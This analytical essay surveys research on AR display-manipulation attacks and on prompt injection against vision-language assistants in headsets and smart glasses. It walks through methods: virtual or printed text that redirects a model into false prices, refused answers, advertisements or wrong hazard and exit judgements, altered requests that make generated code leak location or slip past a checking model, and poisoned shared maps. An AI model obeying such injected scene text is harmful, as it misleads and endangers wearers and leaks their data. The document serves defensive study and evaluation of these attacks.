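SwitchAR needed a reconstruction of a whole room, but a display attack can change just one character. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) gives the example of a motorway sign for exit 3. Virtual content turns the "3" into an "8", and a driver looking for exit 8 takes the wrong exit. This is an example of visual information manipulation, the paper's term for virtual content that changes the meaning of a real scene. Of all display attacks, these manipulation attacks are the most similar to prompt injection, because many of them work through words that seem to belong to the scene.

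### Seven ways to change what a scene means

Xiu and Gorlatova of Duke University classify the attacks by format and purpose. The virtual content can alter single characters, a word or phrase, or a pattern, which is a colour, symbol or arrow that conveys something without text. Its purpose can be to replace information, obscure it or add something false.

They keep seven of the nine combinations. Hiding one character usually spoils the whole word, and a single added character rarely means anything, so the only character attacks they include are replacements.

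| Format | Purpose | Example from the group's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Replace | An exit number changes from 3 to 8 |
| Phrase | Replace | An allergy warning names milk instead of nuts |
| Phrase | Obscure | A blank patch covers the number on a speed-limit sign |
| Phrase | Add | A message invites drivers to park beside a no-parking sign |
| Pattern | Replace | The arrow on a one-way sign points the other way |
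| Pattern | Obscure | An electricity warning symbol disappears |
| Pattern | Add | A false U-turn sign appears |

The formal definitions compare $T_r$, the set of meaningful items in the real scene, with $T_a$, the set in the augmented view. Obscuring removes items, so $T_a \subset T_r$. Adding introduces items, so $T_r \subset T_a$, and at least one new item must contradict the real scene. Replacing keeps the number of items the same but changes the meaning of at least one.

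The formulas do not always match the examples. An attack counts as a character attack if it changes at least one character and keeps the number of characters the same, even if it also fits the other text format. "Nuts" and "milk" both have four letters, so the formula would class the allergy warning as a character attack.

The condition on added content matters more. A virtual notice that a lift is out of order may send people up the stairs without contradicting anything in view, so it would not be an attack under the definition.

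### Who notices an altered sign

The group's dataset, AR-VIM, contains 452 pairs of short videos from 202 scenes. Each pair shows the same scene with and without virtual content. For 307 pairs, the researchers displayed background pictures on a large monitor and filmed them through a phone. They recorded the other 145 pairs in real places with a Meta Quest 3 headset.

In AR-VIM, 241 pairs contain an attack and the other 211 contain harmless virtual content, often in a similar style but placed or worded so that the scene keeps its meaning. The 2023 and 2026 experiments had no such harmless content for comparison. AR-VIM includes it to test detectors, not to measure what people do.

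To check the labels, 26 people each watched 40 pairs and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the AR video contained an attack. Average agreement with the labels was 4.53, after the researchers reversed the scale for harmless videos. Agreement was somewhat lower for patterns, probably because people interpret symbols less uniformly than text. The 1,040 ratings averaged between two and three per pair, so they support the dataset as a whole better than they support any single label.

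It also does not measure how many people would notice an attack, because the raters had just heard what these attacks were and could compare the altered scene with the original. A wearer normally gets no such explanation and sees only the altered scene.

*Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the same researchers showed people only the altered view. They built a miniature city with toy buildings, trees and roads on a 90-by-60-centimetre corkboard. A visitor wearing a Quest 3 steers a remote-controlled car to a named building while obeying traffic rules. In the headset, the hospital is labelled "hotel" and the hotel is labelled "clinic", and false road signs and virtual concrete blocks appear along the route.

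In a pilot with three people, two did not notice the changed labels and drove to the hospital when asked to go to the hotel. Three people are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and a toy hospital offers fewer clues than a real one with ambulances outside. The researchers planned a full user study.

*Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality*, heise online's report on the demonstration, suggests visible labels of origin and a "reality button" that would hide every overlay at once. On a pass-through headset, the button would restore the real exit number, and it would work even for signs too far away to check by touch. But the wearer has to think of pressing it, and participants in the earlier studies rarely suspected an attack.

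### How VIM-Sense works

An automatic detector checks the augmented view whether or not the wearer suspects an attack. The Duke system, VIM-Sense, takes aligned images of the real scene and the augmented view, captured at the same moment. A nearby computer runs optical character recognition (OCR) on both images to extract the text. It then copies both sets of words into a prompt. If the scene has no text, or the text has not changed, it writes that in the prompt instead.

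The computer then sends the prompt and both images to a VLM in the cloud. Following the prompt, the VLM describes the real scene and the virtual content, then assesses whether that content interferes with the original information. It finishes with a yes or no on whether the content could lead to misunderstanding, distraction or harm. The computer extracts that answer and returns it to the AR application.

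The system classified 88.94% of the pairs correctly with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the VLM. It missed 26 of the 241 attacks and wrongly flagged 24 of the 211 harmless pairs. Its accuracy was lowest on added symbols, at 77.42%. Overall accuracy was 75.00% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 54.65% with LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The latter is hardly better than the 53% from labeling every pair an attack.

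Text recognition contributed less than the design might suggest. Without it, GPT-4o still reached 86.95% accuracy, a difference of nine pairs. Accuracy fell to 62.83% when the researchers also removed the staged questions and asked only whether the scene contained manipulation.

The prompt's description of users also made a large difference. The standard prompt describes the user as "not so easy to be fooled" and unaffected by obviously virtual content. When Xiu and Gorlatova instead described users as easily fooled, the VLM missed only 13 attacks but flagged 125 harmless pairs. The standard wording gives the best accuracy on these labels, but the Vision Pro study casts doubt on the assumption behind it, because shoppers and walkers in that study changed their behaviour in response to things they knew were virtual.

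Accuracy on AR-VIM is also weak evidence of how useful the alarms would be in daily life. More than half the pairs contain an attack, whereas nearly all the overlays a wearer sees are presumably harmless. If one overlay in a hundred were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, a thousand overlays would produce about 9 correct alarms and 113 false ones. People might learn to ignore the warnings, or might hesitate at genuine signals, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment did after a few attacks.

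### Seven seconds on foot

In a simulation that used the AR-VIM videos, VIM-Sense with GPT-4o took an average of 7.07 seconds from the appearance of virtual content to a verdict. In 30 trials on an Android phone, the average was 7.17 seconds from button press to result. The phone measurement excludes the time a person takes to become suspicious enough to press the button.

People walk outdoors at about 1.31 metres per second at their usual pace, according to *Outdoor Walking Speeds of Apparently Healthy Adults*, a review of 35 studies by Murtagh, Mair and colleagues (2020). A wearer would therefore cover about nine metres before the verdict arrived. Someone who has followed a false arrow down a hospital corridor can turn round, having lost a few seconds, but someone who has stepped into a road because of a false signal may be in front of a car by then.

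At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver travels almost 200 metres during the seven-second check and could easily take the wrong exit before it finishes. Xiu and Gorlatova accept that the system may be too slow for AR-assisted driving and recommend it for slower uses such as indoor navigation and assembly training. A headset could hold back new content until the check finished, but this would also delay every useful arrow by seven seconds.

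ViDDAR, an earlier system from the same laboratory, takes under a second to detect virtual content that blocks important real objects, and its accuracy is above 92%, according to Duke I3T Lab's *New Publication* (2025). Judging whether the meaning of a scene has changed takes much longer, and a more capable model is not necessarily faster.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on 312 videos. Half of the videos contained virtual items that contradicted each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside text directing the user right. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 88.14%, but took more than 19 seconds, while GPT-4o reached 84.62% in about seven. Newer models may be faster and more accurate.

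These VLMs saw only the augmented view, which is simpler to capture than a matched pair of images. The drawback is that they checked for disagreement among virtual items, so they would probably miss a single false sign with nothing to contradict it. The paper leaves the effect of such content on headset wearers' behaviour to future work.

Another approach is to compare the current view with recent ones. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) describes CADAR, which tracks objects and their relationships through a video and flags statistically unusual changes. On an extended version of AR-VIM, CADAR identified the type of attack with 80.1% accuracy, against 69.4% for the next best system, Gemini 2.5. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers scored CADAR frame by frame and the other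 systems once per video.

CADAR had difficulty with very small edits, such as a single changed character. It also depended on earlier frames of the scene. Its accuracy on altered text rose from about 55% with three earlier frames to about 80% with eleven. If a sign were already false when it first came into view, CADAR would presumably have no clean frames of it for comparison.

### False signs from a shared map

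The attacks so far have assumed hostile software on the wearer's device. *That Doesn't Go There* (Slocum, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), presented at USENIX Security in 2024, shows that false content can also arrive through a legitimate application. Some AR services let people leave virtual objects at real places for others to find. These services keep a shared map in the cloud of each place's visual features and the virtual objects attached to them. A phone sends camera images, sometimes with location and motion data, and the service returns the objects attached to that place.

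In the threat model, the attacker is an ordinary user with an unmodified application and no special permissions. The attacker needs images of the target place and sometimes its coordinates, but no access to the victim's device or the company's servers. A write attack puts a false object somewhere the attacker is not present, and a read attack retrieves a private object from a distance. Both work because the services did not verify that users were at the location indicated by their data.

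Slocum and colleagues tested two Google services and Mapillary, Meta's crowdsourced street map. On Google's Cloud Anchors, write attacks succeeded in 56 of 96 trials when the scene had not changed. They succeeded in all 16 trials at an outdoor barbecue but in only 1 of 16 in a garden, where legitimate users would also have had trouble placing objects.

Mapillary accepted image sequences with false locations in all eight rounds of testing. It had no public AR viewer, so the researchers built a simple one on its open-source software. In that viewer, a "dig safe" sign appeared beside an underground gas line. They also got a non-existent stop sign added to the map. They used test accounts and private sessions so that no outside users were affected, and they reported their findings to both companies. No one took part as a victim, so the experiments show that false content can reach a display but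 not that people would act on it.

The victim's application would be displaying exactly what the service sent, so removing malicious applications from the device would not help. VIM-Sense might not help much either, since a camera image of the ground may contain nothing to contradict a sign about a buried pipe. The company running the map could do more, by restricting who may add content or checking that contributors are physically present. A prototype by Slocum and colleagues used depth cameras to distinguish real places from pictures of them, with 84% precision and 80% recall, but many phones have no depth camera.

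A poisoned map is closer to a printed sign than to a compromised application in the access an attacker needs. But only users of the map service see the virtual sign, and the company can delete it for all of them at once.

### Believing a sign and obeying an instruction

The driver who leaves at the wrong exit is still trying to reach exit 8, but the altered number has misled the driver about which exit that is. An injected instruction can instead give the assistant a different task from the one the wearer set, without stating anything false.

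People also obey signs. The visitors to the miniature city had agreed to follow traffic rules, so a false stop sign worked on them as a command. But drivers stop at a stop sign because they believe a road authority put it there, and most would ignore the same word on an advertisement. A false virtual sign therefore has to look as if it came from someone with the authority to give the order. A VLM may follow the words on a poster even though whoever wrote them has no such authority.

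An "8" on the sign for exit 3 is wrong for every driver, so a detector can find the error by comparing the display with the real sign. To tell whether a command is an attack on an assistant, a detector needs to know what the user asked for. *Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this principle for software agents that use websites. It has 9,954 pairs of user instructions and screenshots, and the same text on a page can be legitimate under one instruction and an attack under another.

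Some VLMs handled that relationship badly. The researchers took attacks that each model had correctly flagged and changed the user's instruction so that it endorsed the suspicious command. GPT-5.6-luna stopped flagging 99.9% of these cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B stopped flagging only 58.7%. Qwen3-VL-32B seems to have responded partly to what an attack looks like, regardless of what the user wanted. A guard like that in smart glasses might flag a sign as an attack even when the wearer has asked the assistant to follow its directions.

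VIM-Sense is itself a VLM application that reads text from the scene and copies the words from both images into its prompt, including any an attacker wrote. Nobody appears to have tested whether injected text could change its result. Xiu and Gorlatova report no such experiment, and Xiu and colleagues assume in their threat model that the detector's cloud VLM is trustworthy, which puts attacks on it out of scope.

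The nearest evidence comes from a different task. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that text added to a picture could inflate the scores given by all eight VLMs tested, including GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision. For wearable assistants, *Devil in the Lens* (2026) proposes masking suspicious text before it reaches the model. That would be awkward for VIM-Sense, which has to read an altered sign to detect the change.

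## Headsets and glasses with a built-in language model

VIM-Sense uses a language model to check what a wearer sees, but many newer systems use one to help decide what the wearer sees or hears. Zhang and colleagues attacked four such systems in 2025 and got false, useless or harmful output from all of them. One attack combined prompt injection with a display attack. Virtual text on the display redirected the model, and the model's answer then gave the user a false overlay.

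### How the systems differ

Zhang and colleagues sorted 25 published systems by their inputs, the number of models they use, what triggers a call to a model, and the form of the output. Fifteen of the 25 take camera images and 17 take microphone audio. Some also use the wearer's gaze direction or motion sensor data. Text in a room can reach the model only in the 15 systems with a camera.

Ten systems use one language model and 15 use several, often in a chain. For example, one model might describe the scene and another might use that description to write an answer. A false statement that enters early can pass through the later stages even if they all work correctly. The two groups are not clearly separated. XR-Objects, a Google prototype and one of the four systems attacked, is listed under one model in this classification and under several in the summary of the attacks.

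Seventeen systems call the model on request, seven call it in the background, and one has no entry for this feature. All ten systems that generate code wait for a request. Among those that speak or display an answer, seven wait for a request and seven call the model in the background. Designers can switch a system from one method to the other fairly easily. Zhang and colleagues class XR-Objects as a background system, but in the version that *XR Blocks* (2025) describes, the user makes a long pinch to have objects identified.

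The form of the output affects how long an error lasts. A false spoken answer is over in seconds, although the listener may keep believing it. A false overlay can stay on an object as long as the application displays it. Generated code can create virtual objects that keep behaving wrongly after the model has finished.

### Four demonstrations

The four attacks cover speech, overlays and code.

| Device and software | What the attacker altered | What the model did | What the user received |
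|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest 3 with QuestCameraKit | Added a second request | Answered it separately | The attacker's answer in place of the real one |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses with Meta AI | Text on a product or screen | Gave false information or abandoned the question | A misleading spoken answer or an advertisement |
| Android with XR-Objects | Virtual text in the image sent to the model | Returned false details about a product | A menu with a false price, name or calorie count |
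| HoloLens 2 with LLMR | The text of the user's request | Wrote code for the altered request | Wrong or obstructive objects, deletions or leaked data |

Zhang and colleagues present individual examples, without attack success rates or human participants. The examples are good evidence that these attacks are possible, but they don't show how often the attacks would work or how many people would believe the results.

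On the Quest 3, the model gave a correct answer to the user's question, but the user never heard it. QuestCameraKit is sample code for applications that send a spoken question and a camera image to GPT-4o and read out the reply. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a Meta release, but the news site UploadVR reports that Meta engineer Roberto Coviello published it separately from the company's official samples.

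When the malicious code detected that the user was making a request, it sent its own, and the reply to the attacker's request drowned out the reply to the user's. One user asked the way to a door and heard the wrong direction. Another asked for a description of the scene and heard the start of a long story. GPT-4o refused the attacker's request when it was too obviously dangerous, but the refusal still helped the attacker by drowning out the answer the user wanted.

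This is closer to an audio version of a display attack than to prompt injection, because false output hid a genuine answer. Unlike the ringtones in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the sound carried a message, but nobody tested whether listeners would believe it.

The attack on the HoloLens 2, a headset with transparent lenses, altered the user's request before the model received it. *LLMR* (De La Torre, Banburski-Fahey and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which people create virtual objects by asking for them. One model breaks the request into steps, others summarise the scene and select relevant skills, and the Builder model writes the code. The Inspector model checks the code before it runs.

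After the attacker changed the request, a user who asked for a sphere could get a cube, or a sphere blocked by a larger object. Other changed requests produced an invisible object that blocked interaction, deleted everything else in the scene, or made the code record the user's location and motion. Zhang and colleagues report that every attack got past the Inspector. De La Torre and colleagues designed the Inspector to catch code that would not compile or would fail when it ran, and malicious code can pass both tests.

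The Builder also could not distinguish the words from the user's own, because they arrived in the field reserved for the user's request. Scene text, by contrast, arrives in the camera image, which an assistant's software can distinguish from words that came through the microphone, even if the VLM then obeys words in the image.

After LLMR, *Vibe Coding XR* (Du and Hersh, 2026) describes a workflow in which Gemini turns a written request into an interactive application for Google's Android XR headsets. The paper presents the workflow as a tool for rapid prototyping, so for now the people most exposed to this kind of attack are probably those building applications.

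### Spoken advice from an altered scene

The Ray-Ban Meta glasses were the only closed commercial product of the four. Zhang and colleagues put stickers on products and text on a screen for the camera to capture, then asked the assistant ordinary questions. They did not try to tamper with the glasses' software.

A sticker led the assistant to give false nutritional information about a packet of biscuits. The example is mild, since the two answers were about 170 calories for one brand and about 200 for another. If the sticker simply looked like another brand's label, this was misinformation, and a shopper could have made the same mistake.

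The text on the screen is clearer evidence of physical prompt injection because it changed the assistant's task. When the wearer asked the assistant to describe the screen, it declined. In one case it offered a greeting instead, and in another it announced a discount at a cosmetics shop. A person would have found the words odd but could still have described the screen.

Two further examples involved no attacker. When the wearer asked how to clean a collection of dirty dishes, the assistant gave the same washing instructions even when a mobile phone was among them. It also recommended a microwave time for a bowl that held a metal spoon and no food. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model associates bowls with food and so assumed some was there. These are serious failures in a product that gives household advice, but they are evidence about its ability to spot hazards, not about how it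 handles hostile text.

The team also tried three of these situations with QuestCameraKit. GPT-4o likewise announced the discount and overlooked the phone, but it did advise removing spoons and other metal objects before using the microwave. Zhang and colleagues think the glasses did worse because Meta AI relied on Llama models, which they consider generally less capable than GPT models.

One better answer out of three only weakly supports that explanation. GPT-4o also told the user that it could not make out the food, so its warning may have been general advice about microwaves. The two systems also had different cameras and surrounding software, so the comparison does not isolate the model's effect.

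Results like these also become outdated quickly. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, warns that firmware updates, model changes, and the wearer's region or subscription can change what a device does. It recommends recording these details with every test. The answers from 2025 show that scene text redirected a commercial assistant at that time, but learning how the current version behaves would require repeating the test.

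### Virtual text that becomes model input

XR-Objects attaches menus to real objects such as bottles and food packets. Google Research built it as a phone prototype because headsets restricted access to their cameras. The software detects an object, takes a screenshot, and crops it to the area around the object. It sends the crop to a VLM, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash in the version that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The model returns details such as name, cost and calories, and the software displays them in a menu that stays beside the object as the user moves.

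The attack works because the screenshot captures the rendered view, which includes virtual content as well as the camera image. The malicious code drew virtual text that a user could easily overlook, and the model read the text in the screenshot and followed its instructions. In one example, a drink's menu displayed a wildly inflated price. In others, the menu showed a false product name or calorie count, omitted allergy information, or contained no details.

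The attack used the display twice. The virtual text redirected the model while barely changing what the person saw, which is prompt injection. The menu then gave the person false information about a real product, which is a display attack. Someone who never noticed the text could still choose the wrong drink because of the menu.

An attacker who can draw virtual text could also draw a false price directly. Using the text to mislead the model instead can put the false price in the application's own menu, where the user expects to find prices. The software also uses the model's answer to decide which actions to offer for an object, so an error can affect more than the displayed words. However, this attack works only if the model follows the text, while a direct overlay doesn't depend on the model.

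Virtual content in AR can affect the language model as well as the wearer. Platform rules that limit how much of the real scene an application may cover would do little against this attack, because the faint text covered almost nothing and caused harm through the model's response to it.

A screenshot can contain virtual text that the wearer cannot see. *Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes* (Xiu, 2026) distinguishes the region $S$ that the system captures from the region $H$ that the wearer can see. Only the system receives content in $R_s = S \setminus H$, and only the wearer sees content in $R_h = H \setminus S$.

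Xiu compared the visible region with the screenshot on a Meta Quest 3 by sitting just under a metre from a whiteboard grid, looking steadily at its centre, and recording the outermost points still visible. The visible region was roughly an ellipse, while the screenshot was a wide rectangle. These measurements come from one person using one headset in one sitting, and the boundary will vary with the headset's fit and the wearer's eyes.

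Xiu then displayed virtual text outside the visible region of a road scene, gave the screenshot to GPT-5.4, and asked which object was most related to safety. GPT-5.4 named the road intersection, although it had named the stop sign when given a picture of the real scene. The answer was consistent with the instruction in the hidden text, but this was a single case, and the two images differed in more than the added text.

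The mismatch also caused an error without hostile text. In a kitchen scene, the wearer had a knife in front of them, but GPT-5.4 chose a stop sign that they could not see. In another case, it read the number on a mock credit card outside the wearer's view. In the reverse case, contact details that the wearer could see were missing from the screenshot, so GPT-5.4 could not supply them.

Xiu suggests capturing a smaller area, masking anything outside the wearer's probable field of view, or showing a preview before the image leaves the headset. A smaller capture would leave out some things the wearer can see, but Xiu considers that the lesser security problem. Neither a smaller capture nor a mask would remove the text in the XR-Objects attack, which was within the user's view but easy to miss.

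Products on sale now also send displayed content to a model. Google's *Use Gemini Live on Android XR* explains that turning on view sharing shares the wearer's full view, and that Gemini can also access the room when no virtual environment covers it. Google promotes Gemini as able to act on what the wearer sees, "whether physical or digital". Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xiu tested Gemini Live, so it is unclear whether virtual text would redirect it.

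### What an attacker could do with only a sign

Most of these attacks depend on a malicious library inside the application, which gives the attacker far more access than a passer-by has. A developer might download one from GitHub or from the asset store for Unity, a widely used game engine. Unity lets the library access much of the same virtual scene as the rest of the application, without the separation that browsers impose between parts of a web page.

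Zhang and colleagues put some limits on the attacker. The library cannot read the application's private data or cancel a request the application has already made. It can only change the circumstances around the request, by adding virtual content, sending another request or editing text that the developer left accessible.

The two attacks that involve no scene text would fail without the library. A sign cannot edit the request field in LLMR or make a Quest application send a second request. The XR-Objects attack would also fail as demonstrated, because only software can add virtual text to the screenshot. Printed text on a real product would appear in the same cropped image, so a physical version is conceivable, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

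The Ray-Ban Meta results still hold, because the attacker needed only a sticker or control of a screen. The discount announcement on QuestCameraKit seems to hold too, since the picture of the screen is the only alteration listed for that example. Missing the phone and the spoon does not require an attacker.

The only harm demonstrated with a sign alone was wrong, missing or unwanted spoken answers. The worst outcomes in the paper, such as leaked location data and deleted objects, all came from the attack on LLMR. In none of the Ray-Ban examples did the assistant send a message, place a call or take any other action, so these demonstrations don't show whether scene text can trigger such actions.

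A malicious library can reach everyone who installs the application, wherever they are. Smart glasses are becoming more exposed to this threat. Meta's Wearables Device Access Toolkit lets a phone application take photos or video from the glasses and send them to an AI model of the developer's choice, as UploadVR reports. Selected partners are already shipping their first integrations, according to Meta's *Build Apps that See, Hear, and Respond*. In May 2026, Meta opened the screen of the Ray-Ban Display to outside developers in a preview, according to PPC Land (2026).

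Wearers must give each app permission to use the glasses, according to UploadVR. Meta's *Explore a New Era of Mixed Reality with the Passthrough Camera API* announced that store apps could use the front cameras on the Quest 3. An app must request two separate camera permissions to do this, but wearers approve the app as a whole. Someone who lets a museum guide app use the camera has no practical way of knowing which libraries its developer included.

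### Advice to developers, and a detector for code

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers stop broadcasting events that reveal when a user is calling the model. Making those events private, along with the fields that hold the user's request, would hinder the attacks on QuestCameraKit and LLMR but would not affect text that the camera captures.

They also recommend keeping the system prompt secret and adding defensive instructions to it. As evidence, they report that QuestCameraKit, whose system prompt was private, was harder to attack than XR-Objects, whose prompt was public. But the two systems used different models and the attacks worked in different ways, so secrecy may not explain the difference.

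For systems that send screenshots to a model, Zhang and colleagues advise limiting access to images that contain virtual content, masking virtual text, or marking which parts of the image are virtual. These measures address the XR-Objects attack directly but would not help with a printed sign, which is a real part of the camera image. Developers would also need to make exceptions for detectors such as VIM-Sense, a use that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

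Their last recommendation is to use the most capable model available, and their defence prototype tests what a stronger model can do. They asked GPT-5 to look for signs of an attack in 14 malicious instructions for LLMR and, separately, in the resulting code. It detected four attacks from the instructions and four from the code. Two of these were the same attacks, so it detected six of the 14 in total. It did especially badly on attacks that leaked data or changed how an object looked or behaved.

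The prototype covers only code generation, so it offers no protection against false speech, false menus or text in the scene. Zhang and colleagues report no test on harmless code, which leaves the rate of false alarms unknown. They suggest that GPT-5 did poorly because models' training data includes too little about the security of XR code.

Another likely reason is that GPT-5 had no separate record of what the user had asked for. Lee and Choi's benchmark for web agents includes the user's request in the test. Code that reads the user's location is normal in a navigation application but suspicious when the user asked for a bouncing ball. A detector for LLMR would need a copy of the request saved before any library could change it.

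## Printed instructions read by smart glasses

Zhang and colleagues showed that a sticker or a screen could redirect the assistant in a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, but they described single examples and reported no success rates. *Devil in the Lens* (Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports success rates. The team put up printed text in real rooms, photographed the scenes through Meta smart glasses and gave the photographs to 12 VLMs. Of the published studies, it seems closest to the case where someone asks an assistant a question near a sign that an attacker has put up.

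The glasses served only as a camera. The photographs went to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, not to the assistant a customer would talk to. The results therefore show how VLMs respond to such pictures without any instructions or filters a maker might add to its own product.

### An attacker with a printer

In the threat model, the attacker can place text where the glasses' camera will capture it but cannot touch the device or know what the wearer will ask. The attacker also cannot see the AI model's internals but can test the model beforehand.

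Li and colleagues tested six kinds of harm.

| Task | What the attacker wanted from the model | Pictures in the digital test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer to an ordinary question | Everyday scenes |
| Directions | The wrong way to an exit | Exit signs |
| Hazards | A false judgement about safety | Staircases |
| Bias | A prejudiced judgement about a person | Faces |
| Framing | A distorted account of an event | News pictures |
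| Offensive language | Profane or abusive output | Everyday scenes |

In all six, the harm lies in what the model tells the wearer. The study did not test whether a sign could make an assistant send a message or spend money. That gap will matter more as assistants take more actions for the wearer. Meta plans to bring an agent to its glasses that could, for example, book a flight while the wearer is jogging, according to Shanklin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*.

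The digital test used 600 pictures, 100 per task, with the text added by software. For the physical test, the team took more than 200 photographs indoors while wearing the glasses. They had already compared candidate texts on digital pictures and kept the ones that worked best. Texts that scored lower in this comparison also did worse afterwards, so the published rates are probably higher than a hastily written sign would achieve.

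### What counted as a success

Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate (ASR) as follows:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[J(y_i) = 1]$$

Here $N$ is the number of trials, $y_i$ is the model's answer in trial $i$, and $J$ is a judge's verdict. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the verdict is "success" and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the exit is on the left and the injected text places it on the right. The attack succeeds only if the model answers "right" without attributing this to the text. If the model answers that the exit is on the right according to a notice on the wall, the attack counts as a failure, even though the direction is the same.

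This rule makes sense because an answer that mentions the notice tells the wearer where the information came from and gives them a chance to look for themselves. But the wearer might still turn right, just as people in the Vision Pro study walked around obstacles they knew were virtual, so the rule may leave out some answers that would have sent people the wrong way.

The judge was another language model, GPT-5.2, and such judges make mistakes. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, compared their automatic judges' decisions with those of one of the researchers. They agreed 88.2% of the time on which task a model had answered, but only 69% of the time on whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.2 is much newer and presumably a better judge, but a difference of a few percentage points between two VLMs still shouldn't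 carry much weight.

### Distance, light and angle

Distance affected the attack success rate more than any other condition the team varied. Attacks on the most vulnerable model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, succeeded 66.7% of the time at 1 metre, 61.9% at 1.5 metres, 50.0% at 2 metres and 28.6% at 2.5 metres. The average rate across all 12 models fell from 27% at the nearest position to 13% at the farthest, and the rate for GPT-4o fell from 26% to zero.

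Li and colleagues attribute the drop to legibility, which fits the results of *Reading Between the Pixels*, in which Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four VLMs harmful requests as pictures of text. The attacks' success rate was low when the text was very small and levelled off once the models could read it.

Printed instructions may still work from more than 2.5 metres away. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of up to 98% and little loss with distance. The limit will presumably also increase as cameras and models get better at reading text.

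Light and angle mattered less. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate fell from 55% in bright light to 48% in dim light, and from 61% from the front to 52% at a 45-degree angle. For most other models, it fell by a few points. Three models were slightly worse at resisting the text in dim light than in bright light, but each difference amounts to about two photographs and is probably noise.

### Rates of 60% and 100%

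The abstract reports success rates of up to 96% in simulation and up to 60% in the real world. Yet the paper's table of results by task, which covers the physical photographs, has five entries of 1.000. Three are for Qwen3-VL-235B (refusal, directions and hazards), one is for Gemini 2.5 Flash (refusal), and one is for Qwen2.5-VL-72B (hazards).

The paper does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that 60% is a rounded average over all tasks for the most vulnerable model. No published figure is exactly 60%, but several averages for Qwen3-VL-235B are close, including the 61% for photographs taken from the front.

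| Model | At 1 m | At 2.5 m | Average of the six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67% | 29% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 29% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26% | 14% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24% | 19% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 2% | 7% |
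| Llama 3.2 11B | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 5% | 7% |

The last column averages the paper's figures for the six tasks, which come from bright photographs taken within 2 metres. The average over all models and tasks is 27%. The 60% figure roughly describes the worst model over all the harms, and the 100% figure describes the worst combinations of model and task, so neither is typical.

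Each entry also seems to be based on few photographs. Nearly all the task figures are multiples of 1/26 (0.038 is one success in 26, 0.346 is nine, and 0.961 is 25), which suggests about 26 photographs per task. The same reasoning suggests about 42 photographs at each distance, or around seven for each of the six tasks.

A perfect score on 26 photographs is compatible with a true rate of about 87%. That calculation assumes the photographs are independent, which they probably aren't, because the team photographed scenes from several distances and angles. The team reports more than 200 real-world environments in the abstract but more than 200 images in the description of the experiment, so there were presumably far fewer than 200 different places. These limits don't cast doubt on the danger to Qwen3-VL-235B, but they do mean the ranking of models in the middle of the table could easily change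 with a new set of rooms.

### Which answers a sign could change

Text in the scene was best at changing practical decisions. The average success rate was 49% for hazards, 37% for directions and 34% for refusal, compared with 25% for bias, 12% for framing and 7% for offensive language. Li and colleagues also distinguish decisions from content. One possible reason for the gap is that developers train models hard against abusive output, which is easier to recognise than a wrong answer about a staircase.

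The averages combine very different results from individual models. Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged hazards in 88% of trials on one task and refused to answer in 100% of trials on another, whereas the rates for Gemini 3 Flash were 0% and 4%. But the newer model did worse on directions (54% against 23%) and on bias (92% against 77%). A company that replaces the model in its glasses might remove one weakness and introduce another, and would have to repeat the whole test to find out.

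GPT-4o and both Claude models never gave the attacker's direction to an exit, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 misjudged hazards in 62% of trials. A wearer with good eyesight can see the stairs and disregard the answer, but someone who wears the glasses because they see poorly may have no other source of information. Li and colleagues single out assistive devices as a concern. Meta warns buyers of its display glasses not to use them for critical or life-saving activities. That advice is sensible, but it does little to help someone who already relies on the glasses to use stairs.

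The study's result for directions is relevant when the wearer asks the assistant to look around and find the way out. It may not apply to the turn-by-turn walking directions that Meta (2026) announced would soon come to its glasses without displays. Those directions presumably rely on a map and the wearer's location, in which case a sign could not alter the route.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

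Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable, and infer that stronger reasoning does not necessarily protect a model from instructions in a picture. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of the models tested, so the clearest check is within the Qwen family, where each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters. The claim about size holds there, with the average rate rising from 7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 38% for the 72B version, and from 35% for Qwen3-VL-30B to 67% for the 235B version.

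However, a low rate can mean either that the model read the text and disregarded it or that it couldn't read the text. GPT-4o's rate of zero at 2.5 metres looks more like a failure to read. If smaller models are worse at reading, their apparent robustness will disappear with a sharper camera.

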